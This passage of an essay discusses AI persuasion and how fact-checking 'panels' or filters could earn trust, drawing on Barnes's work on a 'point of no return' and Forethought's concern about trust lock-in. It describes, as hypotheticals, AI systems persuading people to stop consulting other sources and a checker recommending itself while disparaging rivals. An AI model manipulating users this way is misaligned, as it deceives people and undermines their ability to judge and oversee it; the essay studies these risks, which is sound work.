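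A pattern like this would be useful but rarely decisive. Suppose a certain style of argument is three times as common in misleading answers as in sound ones. If 5% of answers mislead, an answer in that style has only a 14% chance of being misleading. The critic should treat the style as a reason to check the answer, not as grounds for a warning. The research is also risky because a list of techniques that make people believe falsehoods would be valuable to fraudsters and advertisers. The studies also need questions with known answers, so their findings might not apply to contested questions.

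How much of this matters depends on whether users can still follow the arguments. A commenter on Rushing's essay compared AIs to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the dangers in their own field or have political biases. Politicians sometimes trust these advisers too much or too little, but democracies have survived it. The commenter expected AI persuasion to be similar as long as decision-makers could understand the issues with help from advisers on opposing sides. Rushing replied that human advisers can't influence as many decision-makers at once as AIs could, or filter as much of what they read. The two came close to agreeing that the greatest danger comes when AIs are so competent that people are tempted to defer to them on everything. Users reading a panel's notes would then have to choose between experts they couldn't evaluate.

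### Earning trust in time

The calculation assumes that a panel already exists and that some users trust it. Barnes wanted filters in wide use before persuasion became powerful, and warns in *Risks from AI persuasion* of a "point of no return" after which whoever controls highly persuasive systems could take over any attempt to make AI truthful. If people don't trust a filter by then, such a system can talk them out of using one.

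Her test for highly competent persuasion shows what a late panel would face. A person is told in advance that an AI may lie to them and fake its evidence, then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is an even chance that the person then trusts it above other sources for the next few days. The effect doesn't have to be permanent, because the person will come back before it wears off. Barnes gave a 15% chance that this becomes technically possible at least a year before AI can carry out long-range plans. An engine with that ability wouldn't have to answer Engine B's objection about the liver trial, because its users would already have stopped listening to Engine B.

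In her optimistic scenario, independent groups set standards for truthfulness and certify the AIs that meet them. Most people install browser extensions that hide advertisements and anything that doesn't come from a certified human or certified AI. The certified systems win broad acceptance partly because they often report what different groups believe instead of giving a verdict.

Forethought agrees that early tools matter, but worries that people could trust the wrong one. Popularity and trust reinforce each other, so a mediocre checker that arrives first could be hard to replace. It might also recommend itself and disparage its rivals. Forethought calls this trust lock-in and considers it the main danger for tools that track misinformation.

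Automation could make this worse. Until recently, the main limit on such tools was the quality of the models, but now it is the effort people put into building them. Forethought expects AI to do more of that work, so that anyone with enough computing power could build a strong checker quickly. At present, a good misinformation tracker takes editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have more of, whereas computing power is also available to irresponsible ones. Users might then face many impressive checkers and have little idea which to trust.

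Forethought still favours starting early, since some tool will gain the advantage of being first whether or not careful people take part. *AI for epistemics* argues that early differences could grow, because good tools help people recognise and choose other good tools, while people with distorted information find it harder to see what is wrong with theirs. Forethought also wants checkers to leave records that outsiders can inspect when people disagree about which checker to trust. Organisations with good motives but little money could test other people's checkers, which may be cheaper than building their own.

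A new panel therefore has to be careful about what it flags first. If it covered every subject and warned users whenever one critic objected, 85% of its warnings would be wrong on the figures above. Users who learned to ignore it might not return after it improved. It could instead begin with health claims and warn users only when a second search confirms the objection. It would miss more misleading answers, but its early users would have good reason to keep reading its warnings.
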